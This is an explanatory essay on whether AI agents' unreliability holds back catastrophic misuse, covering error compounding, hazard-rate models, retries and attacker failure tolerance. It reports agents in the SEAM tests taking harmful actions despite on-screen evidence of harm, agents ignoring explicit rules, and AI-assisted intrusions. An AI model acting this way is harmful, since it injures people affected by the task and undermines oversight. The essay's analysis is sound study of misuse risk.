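# Does the unreliability of AI agents hold back catastrophic misuse?

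## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI models to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by spreading a pathogen or shutting down the computers that control a power grid. Early concern centred on what a chatbot might explain to someone who wanted to cause such harm. Since then, developers have built AI agents, which can run code, operate web browsers and send messages with little human supervision. But agents make mistakes, and a large harmful project has many steps at which a mistake could end it. Some researchers therefore expect agents to remain much worse at carrying out such a project than models are at explaining one. Others reply that agents can finish increasingly long tasks, and that an attacker, unlike a hospital or a bank, can fail many times and still succeed.

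### Advice and execution

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Any judgment about reliability applies to the model and scaffold together, because the same model can fail in one scaffold and succeed in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 independent experts assessed evidence published before December 2025, says that outside testers reportedly used scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

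Suppose a woman wants to open a bakery. She can ask a model which permits the city requires and what to look for in a lease, then file the forms and sign the lease herself. Information uplift is how much the model's answers raise her chance of opening when she does the work. She could instead give an agent her email account and a payment card and let it file the forms, order the oven and set up the till. Execution uplift is how much her chance of opening rises when agents do parts of the work. The same definitions apply to misuse, where the project is a harmful one.

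Both quantities need a baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, counts only the advantage a determined user gains over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Suppose that 20 in 100 would-be bakers succeed with a search engine, 30 with an adviser and 34 with an agent. Information uplift is then 10 percentage points and execution uplift is 14, so the agent adds 4 points to what advice alone achieves. But if the agent makes enough mistakes with permits, only 25 might succeed with it, fewer than with the adviser, even though both draw on the same information. The claim about misuse is that agents would also do worse than advisers on harmful projects, at least the long and complex ones.

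### The claim

The first part of the claim is that errors compound. Each added step is another chance of a fatal error, so the odds of finishing without one fall as the project grows. An agent that mistypes the bakery's address on the first permit will carry the mistake into the insurance policy and the oven delivery, and it can perform every later step correctly and still fail. The woman with an adviser would probably discover the wrong address at the first counter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which a pop-up advertisement on a website was enough to derail an agent's whole task.

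The second part of the claim is that agents are not good at recovery, which is noticing an error and repairing it before it ruins the task. If they were good at it, compounding would matter less. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested agents on "capture the flag" exercises, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a prepared system. The agents often succeeded on the first try, but once they hit an error, they typically failed to debug their work or change strategy. They also consistently failed the puzzles that required long-range planning.

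The third part is long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep to the same goal and an accurate picture of the situation over a long run of actions. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues studied agents doing harmless work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written those papers judged what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. In an essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, ignored explicit rules about time and page limits, and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When reviewing their own drafts, the agents noticed many of the faults that the human experts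 later found, but they added caveats instead of repairing the faults, so they completed only the first half of recovery.

The same experiment is also evidence against the claim, because the agents completed all of the engineering without human help. They lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue, but an attacker with a fixed target and a known method may need less of that judgement than a scientist does. Two papers are a small sample, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

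Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are natural sources for the sceptical side, but their position is narrower than the full claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described a "capability-reliability gap" and called it a major barrier to agents that automate real-world tasks. Their main example was the self-driving car. Errors on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand their trials only gradually, and the work took more than two decades. Mistakes in booking travel or serving customers are less dangerous, but they still do enough harm to slow learning from real use. Both men also helped to measure the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains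 in reliability.

The pair do not claim in any of this that unreliability protects the public from attackers. Their view of misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) rests instead on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how well society can prepare. They grant that an attacker can skip the slow organisational adoption that holds back ordinary business use. On biological attacks, they point to the need for materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. A more dependable software agent would not by itself supply any of these.

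The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states the full claim most plainly, but only for cyberattacks. It says that autonomous attacks remain limited because AI systems cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage sequences. According to the report, the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and did not recover from simple errors without a person's help. This judgement was about the systems of 2025, and the first reply to the claim is that such judgements go out of date quickly.

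### The reply

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a human expert would need. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that horizons on software tasks double about every seven months. In May 2026 the research organisation METR warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If horizons keep doubling at anything like that rate, a failure in one year's agents is poor evidence about the next year's.

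The other half of the reply would hold even if agents stopped improving. It depends on failure tolerance, which is how many failed attempts a project can absorb before money, materials, time or secrecy run out. A baker with one loan and one lease has very little failure tolerance. Many computer attackers have a great deal, because they can try many targets and would be satisfied with breaking into any one of them. They often also have a success check, a way to tell whether an attempt worked, such as seeing whether a login succeeds.

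Several security researchers have made this argument. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes an adversary who uses agents in an automated process for finding weaknesses, exploiting them and making money from them. For such an adversary, the paper says, failures and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) "do not meaningfully constrain adversarial effectiveness". This claim is part of the paper's description of the threat and is not backed by an experiment. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender is harmed by every miss and is slow to make repairs. Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to deploy a fix, which gives attackers time for many attempts on a known weakness.

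In a report on AI and security policy, Eric Rescorla (2026) agrees with the sceptics that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them, and with their opponents that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) agrees that poor reliability probably hurts offence less than defence, but adds that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's intent, tools and infrastructure, and that more attacks give defenders more chances to trace them. The argument that unreliability hurts offence less may be weaker outside computing. A failed login attempt takes almost no time or resources, whereas a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and time, and the person who ran it may not know that it failed.

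### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about unreliable agents are often answering different questions. One is whether an agent can complete a harmful project unaided. All the weaknesses the claim cites matter fully in that case, because nobody is there to catch the agent's errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Their standard suits an owner who bears the consequences of the failures, but a criminal who bears few of them may find the same agent acceptable.

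Helping a human team is a much easier test for an agent than working alone, because people can recover from its errors and keep the operation coherent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people using AI in cyber operations at the end of 2025 split the operation into manageable pieces, left the technical work to the AI, and stepped in when it went wrong. The report's experts knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish. They did cite one developer's report, from November 2025, of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people intervened only at critical decisions. That one case suggests that an agent could help a human team but could not carry out an attack alone.

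It leaves open whether the agent helped more than advice would have done. To find out, a researcher would have to compare attackers who had an agent with similar attackers who had only a chatbot. The difference corresponds to the gap between 34 and 30 in the bakery example. The answer probably differs by field. Hacking is computer work, and an agent can take over much of it. Making a biological weapon involves physical work that current agents mostly cannot do, though AI advice is already strong. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, an OpenAI model from 2025 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Developers' commitments focus more on how much models help people than on how autonomously they act. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* records that OpenAI promises to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual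 assistance" with biological threats, and that Anthropic promises to track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction.

### Guarding answers or guarding actions

The safeguards developers need depend on how much agents add to the harm people could do with AI advice alone. If agents add little, developers can put most of their effort into preventing harmful answers, by training models to refuse dangerous questions and by filtering inputs and outputs. If agents add a lot, developers must also monitor how agents use their tools, limit what those tools can reach, and be able to stop a run in progress. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, describes risk as moving from information to operations because agents' outputs directly trigger actions. There is little public evidence of safeguards on those actions. The paper cites a 2025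 review of 30 deployed agents in which the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results.

Safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers do not always stop it from taking harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and varied where the agent could learn that a task would harm someone. When the user stated the harm, the agents tended to stop once a page confirmed it. When the evidence was only on the screen, agents often reached the page that showed it and acted anyway. In another version, the evidence of harm was in an email that the task did not require the agent to open. Agents in the main tests opened that email in at most 6% of runs and took the harmful action in more than 92%.

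Narayanan and Kapoor see a deeper obstacle, which affects answers as well as actions. In *AI as Normal Technology* they point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own software. They would put the main defences outside the model, for instance in email filters or in the screening of orders for biological materials. These defences also still work when an attacker runs a freely downloadable model on his own machines, where no developer can watch its answers or actions.

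### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory can show what follows from a given error rate, such as how quickly the odds of success fall as steps accumulate or how many attempts make one success likely, but the error rate itself has to be measured. Controlled tests can measure it for agents working unaided, though mostly on tidy problems such as METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can score. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attacks and defences, come closer to a whole attack, but what they can show depends on how much of a real defender's behaviour the designers include. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the supposed advantages of attackers, including their tolerance for failure, and calls for cyber-range experiments that add realistic obstacles step by step to settle the matter by measurement.

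Only a trial that gives some people AI and others ordinary resources measures uplift directly. Legal and safety limits confine most such trials in biology to harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. The history of weapons programmes partly fills that gap by showing where groups with money and knowledge still failed, though none of them had an AI agent. Reports of real attacks can prove that something is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or how much the AI contributed, because investigators see only detected attacks and can rarely separate the AI's part from other causes. Records of ordinary work cover far more use than any experiment, and show how often agents need human help when users want them to succeed and suffer the consequences if they fail. Expert forecasts and risk models address questions that nobody can safely test, but they are only as good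 as the evidence and assumptions behind them.

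## Theory: how errors add up over a long task

The claim that errors compound has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a project has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a mistake at any step ruins the whole project. If the steps are independent, so that success at one step does not change the odds at the next, the agent finishes the project with probability

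p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step project in 37% of its attempts, because 0.99^100 is 0.37. It would complete a 500-step project in 0.7% of attempts.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this reasoning to argue that language models were "doomed". These models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, then an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as the answer grows. Yet models now write long, coherent documents. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that most tokens hardly matter. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, and propose that serious errors cluster at those tokens. Their argument combines other people's findings,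 and nobody has yet measured the separate error rates it requires on a single test.

The same objection applies to projects. If only 20 of the 500 steps can ruin the project, an agent that gets each of those 20 right 99% of the time finishes 82% of the time. Multiplying probabilities therefore requires knowing how many steps can ruin the project, and nobody has counted them for most real projects.

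Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. At a 50% success rate, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. That improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test made of short questions, but it makes the feasible project ten times longer. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues regard both assumptions as simplifications.

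### The half-life of an agent

Real projects rarely divide into equal steps that someone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured them instead by the time a human expert would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of a fatal error in the next minute's worth of human work is the same however far it has already come. Radioactive atoms decay in this way. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

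S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the agent's 50% time horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. Suppose that H is 10 hours. A 20-hour task lasts two half-lives, so the agent completes it 25% of the time, and a 40-hour task lasts four, so the agent completes it about 6% of the time. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be no longer than 0.32H, or 3.2 hours. For a 99% chance, it must be shorter than nine minutes.

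The formula explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day cannot simply do another day's work afterwards. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

Ord fitted his curve to results that Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR had collected on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR had used a log-logistic curve, which has two adjustable numbers, while Ord's has one. Ord plotted both curves against the results of six agents and judged that they fitted about equally well overall, though his fitted better for some agents and worse for others. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. He did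 no formal statistical comparison, and he left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

He also took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The human experts in METR's data seemed to do better. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4%. This may be because people are better at repairing their errors. But the human figures also combine experts of different ability, which can produce the same slow decline even if nobody repairs anything.

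METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same speed, every 212 and 213 days. Ord points out in the web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that, whatever the shape of the curve, all horizons grow by the same factor only if the hazard rate falls by that factor at every point in the task. If the pattern holds, newer agents are becoming less likely to fail both early and late in a task.

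### A hazard rate that falls

The simplest way to relax Ord's assumption is to let the hazard rate change as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton did this by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe how machine parts fail, to METR's data. In the notation above, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this reduces to Ord's formula. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next stretch.

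Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Based on these estimates, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He notes that the estimates cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved, while the estimate for humans is about 0.37.

The change matters a great deal for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

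| Time a human expert needs | Success if hazard is constant (k = 1) | Success if hazard falls (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

Both curves pass through 50% at 10 hours, so the agent faces the same total risk up to that point in either case. With a falling hazard rate, more of that risk comes early, so short tasks are riskier. The 80% horizon therefore shrinks from 3.2 hours to 1.5 hours (0.15H), and the 99% horizon from about nine minutes to about half a minute. On a very long task, an agent that gets through the early stretch has a better chance of reaching the end than under Ord's original formula.

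This weakens the idea that unreliability protects the public from misuse. A company that wants an agent to handle customers' payments needs near-certain success on short tasks, where the falling curve gives a lower chance of success. A criminal who can repeat whole attempts might accept a one-in-five chance at a 40-hour project, and at that length the falling curve makes success more than three times as likely.

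### Why the data do not settle the shape

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one. Ord reports that the log-logistic fitted better, but too slightly for the data to give much reason to prefer either. Yet the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because, apart from the data, he finds it more plausible, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

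A more basic difficulty is that the curves describe success across many different tasks, so a hazard rate that seems to fall may only reflect differences between the tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and its half-life is 30 hours on the easy ones and 3 hours on the hard ones, with a constant hazard rate within each task. Overall, the agent succeeds on about 50% of 8-hour tasks and 24% of 32-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of 8 hours would give 6% at 32 hours. The overall curve declines slowly because almost all the successes at 32 hours come from easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

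Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that fitting the curve more carefully cannot solve the problem. If a Weibull or log-logistic curve seems to show a falling hazard, tasks of varying difficulty could have produced exactly the same curve while the hazard within each task stayed constant or rose.

Running the agent more than once on the same task provides some of the missing information. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within each task, though it may differ between tasks. Two runs of a 5-hour task then carry the same total risk of failure as one run of a 10-hour task with the same hazard rate. The share of 5-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should therefore equal the success rate of single runs on such 10-hour tasks. The matching single task would be longer than 10 hours if the hazard rate falls during each task, and shorter if it rises.

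Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the most capable models, the matching task was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the original, which suggests a rising hazard. When he compared runs started at different times, this result held for all five leading models in METR's older data set and for three of the five models he could test this way in the newer one. When he used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks on which people had been timed, it held for none of ten models.

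The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. If long tasks are harder per hour, the agent may fail them more often without becoming more error-prone as it works. Zhao suggests separating the two explanations by testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks attempted by 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Part of a success curve's shape may therefore come from using human time to measure difficulty. Using these curves to predict an agent's success on a harmful project of several weeks means extending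 them far beyond the data, where they disagree most.

### What recovery does to the arithmetic

Recovery can change the odds more than any of these differences in shape. Suppose that an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and that it repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage. Only the unrepaired errors are fatal, so the effective error rate is

e(1 − r)

and the chance of finishing n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))^n. Without recovery, the agent with a 1% error rate completed 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1% and it finishes about 61% of the time. If it repairs half of them, it finishes only 8% of the time, and if it repairs 99%, it finishes 95% of the time. Making nine in ten errors harmless does as much for the agent as making it ten times more accurate.

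The formula optimistically treats every error as equally easy to notice and undo. A program crash is obvious, but the wrong address on the baker's permit goes unnoticed until someone at a counter looks at it. Some errors can't be undone even if the agent notices them at once, such as alerting a network's defenders or using up the only sample of a material. Repairs also take time and can introduce new errors. The value of r therefore depends on the project as much as on the agent, and it is highest where there are good ways to check for success and easy ways to undo a step.

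Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* how much recovery from a mistake depends on accurate information. They took 319 cases in which an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had saved a wrong entry, and had another model continue each case from the same point. With a note that had no useful content, the new model got 51% of the next few entries right. With a truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, it got 66% right. They also falsified the record to show that the earlier agent had saved the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. This lowered the score from 50% to 44%.

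These percentages show that an agent can do worse with a tidy record than with an accurate one. They are not estimates of r, because they include entries not yet attempted and because most runs ran out of steps. Pakhomov and colleagues also found that false confidence arises without any tampering. Agents declared the job finished in 1,074 of the original runs, and in 393 of those the plan contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved. The confirmation meant only that the agent's action had gone through, not that it was right.

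### When errors lead to more errors

The formulas above treat an early error as either fatal or harmless, but it could also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required careful execution but no planning or recall of facts from training. They gave a model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

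Almost all the models tested this way got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models could look up numbers and do single additions with hardly any errors as separate exercises, but they had trouble keeping a running total while looking up the next number.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that either all the previous totals were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when their history contained no errors, so the length of the record was not their main problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own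 earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to it. In an agent with this weakness, the hazard rate would rise after the first mistake.

Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. Given a long list of words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Large models that answered without any reasoning failed beyond six. These models are from 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since.

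Models that think before answering can still be misled by earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, each with one or two failed attempts at solving it. They told the models to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Scores commonly fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and new solutions to a number puzzle resembled the failed ones in structure. The models mostly still did worse when told outright that the earlier attempt was wrong. The strongest models' scores fell much less. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut the small model GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52% to 19%, but GPT-5's only from 88% to 82%.

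The two experiments are compatible. A wrong total from an earlier turn is unlikely to change how a thinking model adds the next number, but a plausible failed solution offers an approach to the same problem the model has to solve. An agent that returns to failed work is closer to the second situation.

Other tests of repetitive work also found that error rates were not constant, though the amount of change differed. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that error rates rose by modest factors as the output got longer.

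In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), putting a block of irrelevant text before each step made models lose a running count in every trial, but it hurt their handling of the current input much less. An agent that reads long web pages and program logs constantly encounters irrelevant text.

Sinha and colleagues give the model a correct plan and all the knowledge it needs, and each turn has exactly one right answer. Real projects may lack these conditions and also require planning, so good performance on the task does not guarantee success elsewhere. In another respect the test is harsher than real work, because it gives no credit for correcting an error and the model cannot use a calculator. The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it, depending on the benchmark,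 but acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

### A million steps without an error

A scaffold can lower the error rate without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, single models had usually failed with more than five or six disks.

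Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to several fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so a long history could not affect its answer. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were signs of faulty reasoning. The system completed every move correctly.

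If each copy is right with probability p, and the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, then a required lead of k votes selects the correct answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

(Here k is a number of votes and is unrelated to the Weibull curve.) For the 500-step project with 99% accuracy per step, requiring the winning answer to lead by only two votes would raise the chance of finishing from 0.7% to about 95%. The required lead grows very slowly as the task gets longer, so reliability remains practical to achieve even over a million steps.

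The calculation works only if the copies make different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both of two separate runs. But one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting, because many copies made the same mistake. When a model lacks a necessary fact, most copies may give the same wrong answer, and voting then selects it. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only marginally on their running-total task.

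The puzzle also has features that a real project may lack. The researchers supplied a strategy that was known to work, every move was tiny, and the description of the disks contained everything the next copy needed. No move took effect until the vote was over. Someone breaking into a network or working in a laboratory often has to work out the plan along the way, sees only part of the situation, and learns whether an action was right by taking it. Voting could help with the parts of such a project that resemble the puzzle, and a cheap model may be enough for those parts. Voting cannot supply a missing plan or undo an action that has already exposed the attacker.

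## Theory: how many failed attempts an attacker can afford

Errors that compound within one attempt matter less to someone who can simply start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, since the probability that it fails all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%. An agent that finishes 6% of its attempts at a 100-hour task has a 46% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 50.

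Retries also cost money. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is c/p. At $4 an attempt and a 30% success rate, that is about $13. If p is zero, the attacker can't succeed on any budget. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for comparing language models, uses c/p to measure efficiency.

By this measure, an unreliable agent can be the better buy. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave a cheap model five attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. It fixed 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, fixed 26.7% for $51 with one attempt at each. The price gap has since widened. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and repair security flaws planted in 250 pieces of software. DeepSeek V4.1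 Flash succeeded in 57.6% of attempts at 4 cents per attempt, or about 7 cents per successful repair. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% at $1.85 per attempt, or about $2.76 per successful repair.

These figures cover only the fee for using the model. For a misuse project, c also includes the materials, equipment and people's time that a failed attempt uses up, which may cost far more than the model fee.

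### When the same task keeps failing

The retry formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. But an agent that fails because it lacks a necessary skill will probably fail again. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had even odds on the mixed tasks, it would succeed on half of all attempts, and the formula would predict success on 99.9% of tasks within ten tries. But retries could not raise the share of tasks it completes much above two thirds.

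This ceiling is less certain than it looks, because METR runs each task only six times. If the agent had a 10% chance of completing a task, it would fail all six runs 53% of the time. Someone who could run the agent a hundred times might succeed at some of the tasks it failed in all six runs.

Later tests show the same shortfall, though its size varies. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports three attempts at each of about 3,000 tasks in scientific software. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The table compares some of these results with the formula's prediction.

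| Tasks | Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing security flaws | GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 73% within 4 | 98% |
| Repairing security flaws | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58% | 74% within 4 | 97% |
| Scientific software | Qwen3.8-Max | 23% | 28% within 3 | 54% |
| Office tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 89% within 20 | over 99.9% |

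In the scientific tests, 20 of the 46 software families still had no solved task after three attempts. Retries helped much more on the office tasks. The model that succeeded at least once on 89% of them succeeded all 20 times on only 11%, so it would be too unreliable for regular work but fairly useful to someone who needs only one success.

An agent's owner and an attacker may therefore prefer different agents. GPT-6 Astra repaired 138 of the 250 pieces of software on all four attempts, more than any other agent. It repaired only 44 others on some attempts but not all, so extra attempts added little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 92 such mixed results and repaired slightly more software than Astra at least once. *Bank-World* (2026), a test with 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each, shows the same reversal on a small scale. A Claude Opus model passed six tasks on all eight attempts and 17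 at least once, while a Gemini model passed no task on all eight attempts but passed 19 at least once.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why success rises so slowly across a whole set of tasks. On any single task, the chance of repeated failure shrinks exponentially, in line with the retry formula, and they confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems. But if a few tasks have tiny chances of success, they stay unsolved long after the others, and the average failure rate falls only as a power of k. Suppose an agent's chances on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It solves half the tasks on the first try, and after k tries a share 1/(k + 1) remains unsolved. After ten tries, 9% remain unsolved, compared with 0.1% under the retry formula for p = 0.5. Each halving of the unsolved share requires about doubling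 the total number of tries.

Repeated attempts can add up to a large gain even when progress is slow. Brown and colleagues raised one model's score on a set of software bugs from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, well above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing each bug, the score would have reached 82% after ten attempts. In the same study, a family of older models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

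An attacker can avoid some of this correlation by changing the model or the target between attempts. Different models fail on different tasks. Three of the leading agents in *CWE-bench* together repaired 226 of the 250 pieces of software at least once, compared with 198 for the best agent alone, although the three had twelve attempts at each piece between them and the best agent had four. Changing the target may help more. If a third of targets are beyond an agent's ability, three targets chosen at random will all be beyond it only about 4% of the time. Changing the target doesn't help if the agent lacks a skill that every target requires.

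Having many targets also helps an attacker only if success against any one of them is enough, and harm on a very large scale may require hitting a particular target, or several at once. An attacker with a 30% chance of success against each of ten independent targets has a 97% chance of succeeding against at least one, but a 15% chance of succeeding against at least five.

Finally, p can change. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that results from repeated attempts neither predict nor limit what an agent could do after further training. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's success on security exercises written for high-school students to more than 40% above its starting level, using eight hours on one high-end processor and no outside help. A test of a fixed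 agent may therefore understate what a persistent attacker could get from it.

### Knowing which attempt worked

An attacker who makes a thousand attempts has to find the one that succeeded. Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. When they selected answers without an answer key, using a majority vote or a second model that scored the answers, they lost almost all the benefit of the extra attempts. The share of problems solved rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

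A check that sometimes passes failed attempts causes a related problem. Suppose an agent succeeds 1% of the time and its check wrongly passes 10% of its failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed, and 99 of the 990 failures also pass. Only about 9% of the attempts that pass are real successes, and making more attempts doesn't change that share.

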